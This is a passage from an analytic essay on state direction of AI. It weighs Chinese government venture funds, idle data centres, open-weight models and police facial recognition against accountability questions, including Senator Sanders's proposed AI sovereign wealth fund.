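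The return also depends on what the investor paid and what the software is worth. Beraja and colleagues count products without valuing them, so an app with a million users counts the same as one with none. The funds may have picked firms that would have grown anyway. The return on the $184 billion remains unknown, and Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the gain in innovation justifies the investment.

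Government money may attract private money. Of the 9,623 AI firms the government backed, 4,115 also had private investors, and the government invested first in 71 percent of those. That is roughly 2,900 firms, or three in ten of all those it backed, since the other 5,508 had no private fund behind them. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the firm directly than when the money had come through an intermediary, so they seem to have paid attention to which firms officials picked. Some may have followed because official backing makes permits and contracts easier to get, which doesn't show that the firms had better products.

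Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, come closer to measuring cause and effect. In 2014 the central government restricted the subsidies that cities could give companies, and the cities that had subsidised most turned most strongly to venture capital. For every 1 percent more that a city had spent on subsidies, government venture investments rose by about 0.38 percent and private ones by 0.35 percent. Fewer new firms appeared, but they started with more capital. Patents in these cities also drew more citations, a common measure of quality. Patent numbers also rose, but that result disappeared once the economists allowed for different trends between provinces.

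These results cover all industries and compare venture capital with subsidies. Some of the improvement may have come from ending bad subsidies. If a state has already decided to fund companies, the results are a reason to buy shares instead of giving grants, but they don't show whether private investors would have done better with the money.

The same economists found that government funds tend to invest in older and larger companies than private funds do. This fits poorly with Mazzucato's account, in which the state takes early risks that private investors refuse.

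### Funds that investors avoid and funds that never invest

The Chinese state supplies about six times as much capital to the country's venture and private equity funds as private investors do, yet many fund managers would prefer not to take it. In 2019 the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked 688 managers to rate hypothetical investors who differed in size, location and government ownership. From the ratings they worked out how much money a manager would give up to avoid an investor with government ties. The average was nearly $70 million, according to a summary from a Stanford University research centre, Stanford SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*

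Managers disliked state money mainly because they feared political interference in their decisions. The best-performing private managers disliked it most, so the state may have to work with weaker ones, however good its goals are. Managers did not mind money from local governments, though, because local officials can help a young company with permits and tax breaks.

Many government funds had barely started investing by 2021. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, Wei, Ang and Jia counted 1,849 of them that year, with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion). Only 26 percent had raised their target, and only 34 percent had made any investment. The 34 percent may be too low because it comes from one commercial database. Beraja and colleagues had to search the company register for deals that such databases miss.

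A government fund that never invests wastes little money, but it makes the government's plans look larger than they are. In 2016 Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, helped launch a big-data fund that was supposed to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. Wei and colleagues found no investment by the fund up to 2021. Chen Min'er, the provincial leader behind Guizhou's big-data strategy, had moved to another post in July 2017. A private equity executive told the researchers that new leaders don't want responsibility for their predecessors' funds and start their own instead.

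Official evaluations do little to correct this. While a fund is investing, half of its score depends on policy goals, such as steering private money into favoured sectors, and financial returns are not counted. When the fund closes, returns make up 20 percent of the score.

Some funds have done much better. The national semiconductor fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, well above its target, and Wei and colleagues report a return of 125 percent over its first five years. They interviewed only five people, so their explanations of why the other funds failed are less certain than their counts.

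### Idle data centres

In 2025 China's AI computing centres could supply about 3.8 billion chip-hours, and customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8 percent. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) takes these figures from a state research institute and also cites an estimate of about 30 percent from the server maker Inspur. More than 500 centres were operating by June 2026, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction.

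A more dramatic claim, that 80 percent of the capacity is idle, is less reliable. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* traces it to Chinese local media by way of MIT Technology Review. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that a recent version of the claim mixes AI centres with ordinary data centres, which do work such as hosting websites. It adds that people measure use in at least five ways. For example, one centre in western China had installed less than half of its planned servers and used less than 30 percent of the installed capacity. Counting installed servers would make it nearly half full, although less than 15 percent of its planned capacity was in use.

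Meanwhile, companies that build AI can't get enough good computing power. Alibaba's chief executive says almost no chip in its cloud is idle. A Shanghai network executive told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* reports that some western data centres run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, against an official goal of more than 60 percent. Location is part of the problem, because the national programme moves computing work west, but chatbots have to answer quickly and most of their users live in the east. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the unused capacity partly to software that doesn't run well on the less advanced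 chips.

Officials' incentives made both problems worse. Huxiu reports that local governments judge a project by the money invested and the computing capacity installed, while companies care about what an hour of computing costs and whether anyone buys it. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 name AI in their current five-year plans. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes how even towns and counties now compete for data centres. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province had to develop AI and computing power.

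Beijing has tried to correct the overbuilding. It has ruled out new large data centres in cities where existing ones run below 50 percent of capacity, The Strategist reports. It is also building a national network through which companies can rent unused computing power elsewhere, according to Osaji.

Private investors overbuild too. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed for years, and several went bankrupt. We would need comparable figures for American AI data centres to say which system wastes more. The two systems may differ more in who pays for the waste. Shareholders and lenders lost most of the money spent on unused cable, whereas residents pay when a Chinese city subsidises an empty data centre, and the soft budget constraint makes the city slow to close it.

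Planning has worked better for electricity and construction. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, with few shortages of power or labour. Their firm, which sells data on the industry, puts China's total capacity at 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. State telecoms companies own about a third of China's capacity, but one private company, ByteDance, occupies roughly a fifth of the total.

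### How cheap and how good Chinese models are

The case for state direction looks better when judged by what users get. Osaji puts the price of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, at about $1.71 per million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about $11.25. DeepSeek's models cost less than 1 percent as much as comparable American ones. Price per token can exaggerate the saving, since a weaker model may need more text or more attempts for the same job. Even so, the difference is large enough to matter to a small business or a university in a poor country.

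The best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023 and had ranged from four to fourteen. Chinese developers are further behind the models that Anthropic and OpenAI have built but not released. The gap also depends on the task. Everlyn and colleagues, for example, consider ByteDance's Seedance the best video generator anywhere. A cheap model that is a few months behind is good value for tasks like translating a letter or writing a simple program.

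State support has probably lowered these prices somewhat, through computing vouchers and cheap electricity. But much of the saving comes from engineering at private companies. Most Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which runs only the parts of the model needed for a given question. DeepSeek added a way to compress the information a model keeps in memory while it writes. Competition has also lowered prices. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a very cheap model, and within weeks Alibaba had cut some prices by up to 97 percent and Baidu had made two of its models free.

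Private companies also pay for much of the investment. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu made $20 billion in capital investments, more than twice as much as a year earlier. At that rate, the three would match the $184 billion that government venture funds put into AI between 2000 and 2023 in a little over two years. Some leading developers do receive state money. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised money from state investors in several cities in 2025, but Alibaba and Tencent had already invested in it.

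### Why Chinese companies give models away

Anyone can download the main models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. Osaji reports that Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in both monthly and total downloads. People outside China benefit too. A hospital, for example, can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building and no foreign company can raise the price or withdraw the model.

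The Chinese government has encouraged openness for years. Its 2017 AI plan listed open source among its basic principles, and in 2024 the foreign ministry announced a programme to share models with developing countries. But policy was probably not the main reason Chinese companies opened their models, because they did so at different times. Baidu's head, Robin Li, was still arguing for closed models in 2024. Baidu released its main model openly in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success had shown how many users a company could win that way.

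Companies that are behind have good commercial reasons to release their models openly. Few foreign customers knew DeepSeek or Moonshot, and many would hesitate to send their data to a server in China. A free download gets around both problems. Meta did much the same without government direction in 2023, when it was behind OpenAI and released its Llama models.

The shortage of chips, which American export controls have made worse, also encourages Chinese companies to release their models openly. Huxiu estimates that China's demand for domestic AI chips exceeds 4.2 million a year, while its main manufacturer can make about 2.6 million. A company without enough chips to serve millions of foreign users can still let them run the model on their own hardware. The shortage also encourages the efficient designs that make Chinese models cheap.

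DeepSeek's founder told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that open source was more a matter of culture than of business, and that it earned a company respect and helped it attract talented people. Respect and talent also help a business, so it is hard to tell how much of his support for open source is principle and how much is strategy.

Competition and scarce chips explain the timing of the releases better than state policy does. The state's encouragement probably helped, and so did its decision to allow the releases when it could easily have forbidden them.

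### The 2026 draft export controls

Beijing is now seeking more control over which models leave the country. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, as well as AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry presents the revision as routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

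Under China's draft export controls, people abroad could still use any Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The controls would apply when a company licenses the underlying technology to someone abroad or installs it on foreign servers, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The news site AsiaOne reports that the draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

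The exemption protects models that people have already downloaded, which Beijing could hardly take back. It may not protect future models, because a model isn't public until its developer releases it. On October 22 an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. If the final rules require this registration for every new release, openness will depend on official permission. Officials would have more reason to refuse permission if Chinese models took the lead, because releasing them openly would then give away an advantage over the United States.

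### AI in factories, hospitals and schools

Chinese planners care more about getting AI into everyday use than about having the best model. ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most prominent chatbot, has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. But ByteDance is a private company, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so Doubao's popularity is weak evidence about what planning achieves.

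The state's role is larger in industry. American Affairs reports that a manufacturing plan issued in January 2026 calls for three to five general industrial models, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027. Factories could meet all these targets without making anything better or cheaper. To know whether the public gains, officials would have to measure outcomes such as defects, accidents and prices, and compare factories that adopted AI with similar ones that did not.

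Hospitals have adopted AI faster than researchers can evaluate it. In a 2025 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Tien Yin Wong and colleagues reported that at least 300 Chinese hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models since January, and asked whether this was too fast. There is better evidence for older, narrower medical AI. In 2019 Pu Wang and colleagues published a randomised trial of 1,058 colonoscopy patients in Sichuan. Doctors who used a private company's AI software found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29 percent of patients, compared with 20 percent for doctors without it. Most of the additional growths were very small, and the trial did not test whether fewer people later developed cancer.

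The best evidence that Chinese planning can spread a useful technology comes from before the current wave of AI. From 2004 the government used satellite links to bring lessons by leading city teachers to more than 100 million rural children. Nicola Bianchi, Yi Lu and Hong Song found that pupils with access did better at school and in the job market, with effects lasting up to ten years. Private companies would have had little reason to serve these villages, because the families had little money. Researchers could test AI in Chinese classrooms in a similar way, by comparing pupils whose schools received it early with those whose schools received it later.

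## Whether a state's goals are the public's goals

The fourth premise of the argument for state direction is that the state's goals match the public's, or at least come closer than the goals of regulated companies do. China's satellite lessons served the public well by reaching rural children whom companies had little reason to teach. The same government also requires chatbots to protect the state's image, which benefits their users much less. To test the premise, we need to know what the public interest is and why officials would pursue it.

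### Three accounts of the public interest

The simplest account is that the public interest is whatever people prefer, allowing for how strongly they prefer it. On a well-being account, it is what makes people's lives go well, such as health, safety, knowledge and friendship, whether or not they ask for these things. On a procedural account, it is whatever people would choose through a fair procedure, in which everyone affected has an equal say, can learn the relevant facts and can reopen the question later.

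The three accounts lead to the same conclusion about clean water, but they can lead to different conclusions about AI. Suppose a city of a million people installs an AI system that tracks everyone through street cameras and phones. Serious assaults fall from 10,000 a year to 7,000, and 60 percent of residents want to keep the system. Under the preference account, the city should keep it unless the other 40 percent object much more strongly than the majority approves.

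Suppose that 5,000 people also stop going to addiction clinics because the system records who visits. Most residents never hear about this, so it doesn't change what they prefer. On the well-being account, the harm to those 5,000 people still counts, and the system may do more harm than good.

On the procedural account, whether the system serves the public depends instead on how it was adopted and controlled. There is a good case that it does if the council adopted it after a public debate, limited how long the police could keep records and had to renew it every year. If the police switched it on in secret, nobody knows what a fair procedure would have led to, and residents of the districts with the most false arrests might have refused.

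People who defend a product or a policy tend to use whichever account suits them. Companies point to preferences, since nobody has to use their products, but people can prefer something that is bad for them, as they did with the flattering chatbots. Chinese officials more often point to well-being, citing incomes and safe streets. Opinion surveys, covered in a later section, mostly measure preferences.

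AI creates a further problem because it can change what people value. The economic historian Aaron Benanav proposes that democratic boards direct investment according to several goals at once. *Socialism After AI*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, objects that people form their values partly by using the technology, so they have no fixed standpoint from which to judge it. It adds that "nobody voted to make chatting to bots part of everyday life." Teenagers who grew up with companion apps may expect different things from a friend than their parents do, and those expectations will influence how they vote.

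AI can change what people want, which is a difficulty for the preference and procedural accounts, although television and cars did this too. It is less of a difficulty for the well-being account, because whether a child sleeps enough or learns to read doesn't depend on the child's opinion. The essay recommends many separate experiments, such as AI models run by cities and cooperatives, so that people can try different arrangements and abandon the bad ones.

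### How accountability works

On any of these accounts, officials need to find out how people are doing and need a reason to care. Accountability provides both, because it means that officials have to explain what they have done and that other people can penalise them for it.

Suppose the tracking system wrongly identifies a man as a robber and the police arrest him. An independent court can free him and order the police to check matches more carefully. A newspaper can count such arrests and find that most happen in two districts. A residents' association can bring together people who would have given up alone, and voters can replace the mayor at the next election. These protections depend on one another, because voters can't punish a mayor for arrests they never hear about, and a newspaper won't report them for long if the mayor can close it.

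Even where all four work, they tie a government only loosely to its public. Voters choose one candidate for dozens of issues, and few will base their vote on police software. A majority may be content with a system that harms a minority, who then have to rely on the courts. Money also matters, which is presumably why donors in the AI industry spend it on elections. Elections therefore make it risky for a government to keep doing something that many people know about and hate, but they don't make it want what the public wants.

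### What China's party-state answers to

China's party-state faces no such elections. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that successful countries need both a strong state and a society able to restrain it. China has the strong state, but the essay finds little sign of such a society. The authorities control the media, universities and online speech, and stop people from organising independently, for example in unions. The constitution rules out any challenge to the Party's leadership. On this argument, Chinese officials may now want what is good for the public, but nobody could make them continue if they changed their minds.

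China's economic record fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's expectation that a state nobody can restrain will prey on businesses and discourage innovation. Output per person in China grew nearly fiftyfold in about four decades, according to the essay, and Chinese companies now build some of the world's best AI models. Part of the explanation may be that the Party gave people much more personal and economic freedom while keeping its monopoly on politics, but even so, a government can do a great deal of good without facing elections.

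Defenders of the system reply that its officials answer to the public in other ways. The Party's leaders concluded from the Soviet collapse and the protests of 1989 that they had to detect grievances before these became political. The essay describes officials' daily work as spotting discontent and deciding whether to satisfy it, divert it into state-run channels or crush it. Economic growth keeps most people content. Citizens can also send petitions, write to their mayor or call a complaints hotline, and Beijing ranks its local officials partly by how many hotline complaints they resolve.

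Experiments support part of this reply. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare benefits to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third answered. Officials answered considerably more often when the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to their superiors, but claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member made no difference.

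Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a nationwide experiment on pollution, published in 2024, in which citizen volunteers reported factories that had broken emission limits. Public complaints on social media substantially reduced violations and pollution, while private complaints had a smaller effect. Regulators worked harder on public complaints after the researchers added likes and shares to them.

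In both experiments, officials helped because of pressure. A poor person who asks politely for welfare has as good a claim as one who threatens to protest, but is less likely to get an answer. Officials who respond mainly to pressure will therefore neglect people who are few in number, isolated or afraid to complain.

The two views lead to different predictions, and both differ from what we would expect of an elected government with free courts and newspapers.

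| Problem | If nothing holds the party-state to account | If it answers to performance and fear of unrest | Elected government with courts and a free press |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's product visibly harms many people | Officials act only if it suits them | Officials act, often quickly | Officials act, though lobbying may delay them |
| A product harms a few people whom nobody notices | No remedy | No remedy | A court case or a reporter may bring it to light |
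| The leadership's own policy does harm | The policy lasts as long as the leaders want it | The policy lasts until leaders fear unrest | Opponents can campaign and win office |

China's AI rules partly match the public's goals. Officials acted against companion apps for children, which worry many parents and which no Party leader has a stake in defending. But users still have little protection from the government.

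The end of China's strict pandemic controls may be another example of leaders responding to unrest. In late November 2022 people in several cities protested against lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. We can't be sure the protests caused the change, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering. If they did, it was only after nearly three years of controls.

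In China between 1958 and 1961, local officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because newspapers and opposition parties would expose it. China's government today is far more competent and better informed. But its local officials still have reasons to report good news to their superiors, including about AI, and no independent newspaper can check their claims.

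AI could also weaken the protection that the leadership's fear of unrest gives people. If the police can identify organisers before a protest begins, officials have less need to address the grievances behind it. The same technology could help a well-meaning official notice that a district needs a clinic, but it doesn't give officials a reason to build one.

### A plan for the public to own half the industry

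Most of the objections to the fourth premise so far have been to one-party rule. An elected government can direct AI development too, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a way for the American government to do it in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. Sanders's fund would receive half of every large American AI company through a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock.

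A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. The fund would receive the same proportion of every class of stock, so founders couldn't keep control through special shares with extra votes. If the company later issued more shares, for example to pay its staff, the fund would receive an equal number.

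The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including sellers of large AI models, operators of AI data centres, and makers of AI chips and advanced robots. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would first have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days, which is very little time for a company of Google's size.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose people for each company's board. Its seven members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's directors could pursue these goals even when this cost shareholders money, and nobody could sue them for it. That goes well beyond what the law requires of directors at a public benefit corporation.

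With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority but couldn't pass anything alone. This fits the aim Sanders described in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no". That power would still be hard to use over everyday product decisions, such as the release of the flattering version of ChatGPT, which managers chose without any shareholder vote.

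*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of that, or $350 billion, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. That is just over $1,000 per person for a population of about 340 million.

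This payment is far from certain. Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from the companies' dividends, since the fund couldn't sell its shares. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Chipmakers such as Nvidia earn large profits, but Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $47 billion in May 2026, according to Lichtenberg, and OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026.

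Payments could also vary a lot from year to year. Alaska, whose oil fund Sanders cites as a precedent, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 the year after.

### Why supporters want a public stake

The bill's opening findings call AI "a public resource" because companies trained their models on the books, code, art and conversations of many generations. Paraná makes much the same argument for treating AI as a common good. This is a fairly strong argument for sharing the money, but it doesn't justify setting the public's share at 50 percent instead of 5 or 80.

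Supporters of public ownership also want democratic control. Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker argue for it in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), asking whether the public will have any say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They say the shares that European governments own in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault limit how many jobs move abroad.

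Wilkins and Tucker also criticise how the Trump administration has bought its own stakes in companies. By July 2026 it had announced deals with more than two dozen companies, with little or no public debate. Its 10 percent stake in Intel is now worth five times what the government paid, so taxpayers have gained so far. But Congress has never decided how officials should use such shares.

Sanders's bill is much better in this respect. The commission would have to publish how it voted at least every quarter. Its members couldn't own stock in AI companies, and they couldn't work for one for five years after leaving. If the government is going to own parts of AI companies anyway, these rules would make it easier for voters to see what it does with its stakes.

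### Who would control the commission

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's adviser on AI, objected that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. He warned that America could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style system for scoring citizens' behaviour. The bill contains no such system, but a government that held half the votes in every large AI company would be better placed to ask for users' data than one that had to go to court for it.

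Much depends on whether the commission would be independent of the president. The bill would let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, set the same three grounds. In late June 2026, within two weeks of the bill's introduction, the Supreme Court struck down the FTC restriction and let President Trump dismiss an FTC commissioner for disagreeing with his priorities.

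The ruling covers multi-member agencies that exercise executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. Sanders's commission might be exempt if courts decided that casting shareholder votes isn't an executive power, but its supporters can't count on that. If the ruling did apply, any president could dismiss commissioners at will.

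As another safeguard, the bill allows no more than four of the seven commissioners to come from one party. The FTC had a similar limit. Trump removed its Democratic members and left their seats empty, so only Republicans remain, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. A president could do the same to the AI commission and then control half the votes in companies that many Americans use for news, work and private conversation.

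The judges disagreed about what accountability requires. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials whom the president can remove are "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". On that view, accountability depends mostly on a single election every four years. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that the ruling gave presidents a licence to defy the law. Her view fits the tracking example better, since a voter who disliked how the president used AI would have one vote to express both that and their views on every other issue.

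### Whether an owner can regulate its own companies

Ownership also gives a government a reason to be lenient with the companies it owns. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that if the fund profits when Nvidia's value doubles, its managers will promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

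The payments to the public could make ordinary voters do the same. Suppose a strict testing rule would prevent serious harm but lower the value of AI companies by 10 percent. If payments fell in proportion, everyone would receive about $100 less a year. People would notice the missing $100 but would not see the harm the rule had prevented.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier say Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on the climate. Norway is a mixed example, because it has also taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991. Volkswagen, one of Wilkins and Tucker's examples, is more worrying. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the company's votes and has seats on its supervisory board. Volkswagen still cheated on emissions tests for years, until American regulators, who had no stake in the company, exposed the fraud in 2015. Before the state's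 premier spoke to parliament about the scandal, his office sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech. He later said this was to check the facts.

The federal government's purchase of Intel shares fits this pattern, since the deal also removed conditions on an earlier grant. The pattern may help explain why some AI companies welcome a public stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but it can't stop a future Congress from paying for one out of the ordinary budget.

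The American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* (2026), from a centre-right think tank, adds that one owner would have directors on the boards of companies that are supposed to compete. Those directors might manage the industry as a whole, which would slow innovation and keep newcomers out. In the release race, though, a common owner would be useful if it could make rival laboratories wait. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals. The commission could urge caution at each company separately, but agreeing on the same three-month delay for all of them might break the law.

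### Whether public ownership would help workers

Some socialists oppose the bill too. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI*, published in July 2026, argues that AI is designed to cheapen labour. Workers can bargain for good wages because they know things that employers need, and employers buy AI to get that knowledge for less. A translator whose employer replaces her with a model loses her job whether a billionaire or a public fund owns it.

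Sanders thinks the commission could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. But it would control the companies that sell AI, not the translator's employer, who decides whether to dismiss her. The commission could refuse to let a laboratory sell software for replacing translators, but that would also keep the software from people who can't afford a translator. The fund would also earn more when more employers replaced workers with AI, and a payment of $1,000 would replace little of a lost $50,000 salary.

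The Jacobin article goes too far in saying that nationalising AI would change nothing. *Socialism After AI* mentions the historian David Noble, who found that factory owners chose ways to automate that moved knowledge from workers to managers, even when other methods were more efficient. If owners shape a technology to suit themselves, different owners might shape it differently. A public owner could pay for software that helps nurses do more instead of software that replaces them, if it accepted a lower return.

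### Trusts and publicly built models

Another Jacobin article, *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes*, from August 2026, doubts that a large public stake would produce good results, given the state of American democracy and the political power of the very rich. It prefers purpose trusts, which would depend less on the federal government and hold property for a stated aim instead of for particular people. One trust might run a laboratory for medical research and another might run one for education, so people with different priorities wouldn't have to fight for control of a single owner.

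Anthropic already has a purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and gained the right to elect some of its directors, and over time a majority. Anthropic designed the arrangement so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, which limits how far the trustees can go against investors.

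Trusts spread power among more people than a federal commission would, but they do little to make those people answer to the public. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and voters cannot remove them. If the trustees misjudge what is good for humanity, the public can only complain or ask the government to regulate the company.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather keep sharing money separate from controlling AI. A government could collect the money through taxes, such as a tax on the energy data centres use. To influence what companies build, it could develop its own AI model, a "public option" that private products would have to match or beat to win customers.

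In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released such a model, called Apertus. Anyone can download it, and the developers also published the training data and methods, which most companies keep secret. They left out material from websites that had asked AI developers not to use it. They included text in more than 1,000 languages, among them Romansh, which has so few speakers that a company would have little reason to include it.

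Apertus was cheap by industry standards. Training the larger of its two versions took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million to $18 million at commercial rents of $2 to $3 an hour. That excludes salaries, failed experiments and building the supercomputer. The developers used roughly two-thirds of the computation that would make a model count as large under Sanders's bill.

On a set of general language tests, the larger version averaged 67.5 percent, about the same as a Llama model of equal size that Meta had released a year earlier. It was weaker at mathematics and programming. Nathan Sanders and Schneier concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The model is therefore a poor test of their idea, since a public option puts pressure on companies only if customers might switch to it. A school that needs a private, well-documented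 model for simple tasks might switch, but a software company wouldn't.

### State direction by elected governments

Apertus shows that a democracy can build AI for public purposes, but it is hardly an example of state direction, because researchers chose most of its goals and Swiss companies remain free to ignore it. South Korea's programme is closer to state direction. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, most of them led by large companies, to develop national AI models with public support, and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews. Voters can replace the government that set this goal. It is too early to say whether they have gained from it, and Nathan Sanders and Schneier warn that national AI programmes of this kind often make the public pay without giving it control.

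Elected governments can set goals for AI companies without censoring chatbots or banning opposition parties, so the faults of one-party rule don't count against state direction in general. But elections alone don't make the fourth premise true. The Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC shows how quickly a government can lose a safeguard that people had relied on for 91 years. Giving that government half of every AI company would make such a loss more harmful, because whoever wins the next election would gain power over both the companies and their regulators.

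The damage depends on how much control the state has taken. If a future Swiss government tried to turn Apertus into a propaganda tool, people could keep using the version they had downloaded or switch to a privately developed model. Americans would have fewer alternatives if a president misused half the votes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business at once.

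## State-linked surveillance

A government's goals for AI can differ most from the public's when it comes to surveillance. Chinese police forces have bought facial recognition on a large scale, and their purchases seem to have made AI companies more innovative and protests rarer. American companies also watch people closely, mainly to sell advertising, and US police and immigration agencies buy some of the data. People wrongly flagged by a surveillance system have better legal remedies in the United States than in China, but the American remedies also have large gaps.

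### Police purchases, protests and software

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether autocratic rule and AI innovation can strengthen each other. They linked three sets of Chinese records. The first lists 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (such as boycott threats) that news media reported between 2014 and 2020. The second contains 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other public-security bodies, including one for a system covering at least 30 million people. The third lists new software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies registered with the industry ministry.

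Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so the economists used the weather to test whether unrest was the reason. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers in a particular city, and police budgets have no effect on the weather. The economists used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, best predicted local unrest. When they counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, police still bought more facial recognition afterwards.

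Whether the technology reduces unrest is harder to tell, because the places with the most unrest buy the most surveillance equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore examined how strongly unrest in each area responded to weather that favours protest. Their units are standard deviations, which reflect how much something normally varies. In an area with an average stock of police facial recognition, one unit more of protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 units. In an area whose stock was one unit higher, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 units, a quarter less. A larger stock of both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by at least half.

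AI purchases by hospitals, schools and state banks made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local government. But the estimate for facial recognition is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The economists then followed companies that won their first police contract in an area with recent unrest. Within two years these companies had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting as those whose first contract in such an area was with a non-police body. Exporting was rare, however, with 176 deals among all 7,837 companies.

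These figures count new software products, most of which Beraja and colleagues describe as small inventions. They can't tell whether facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI. They also don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, or its AI innovation mainly to repression.

### What this means for the case for state direction

On innovation, the study supports state direction. A government that badly wanted a technology bought a lot of it, and the suppliers became better at making products for other customers. Democracies have had similar successes, such as the internet research funded by the US military agency DARPA. The effect may not require repression, since police contracts from calmer areas seem to have led to nearly as much commercial software.

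The study suggests that this surveillance works against the public interest. Chinese officials respond to grievances partly because they fear unrest, and facial recognition weakens that pressure without resolving the grievances themselves, such as unpaid wages or a polluted river. Fewer violent riots would benefit the public, but the economists report no separate result for violent protests.

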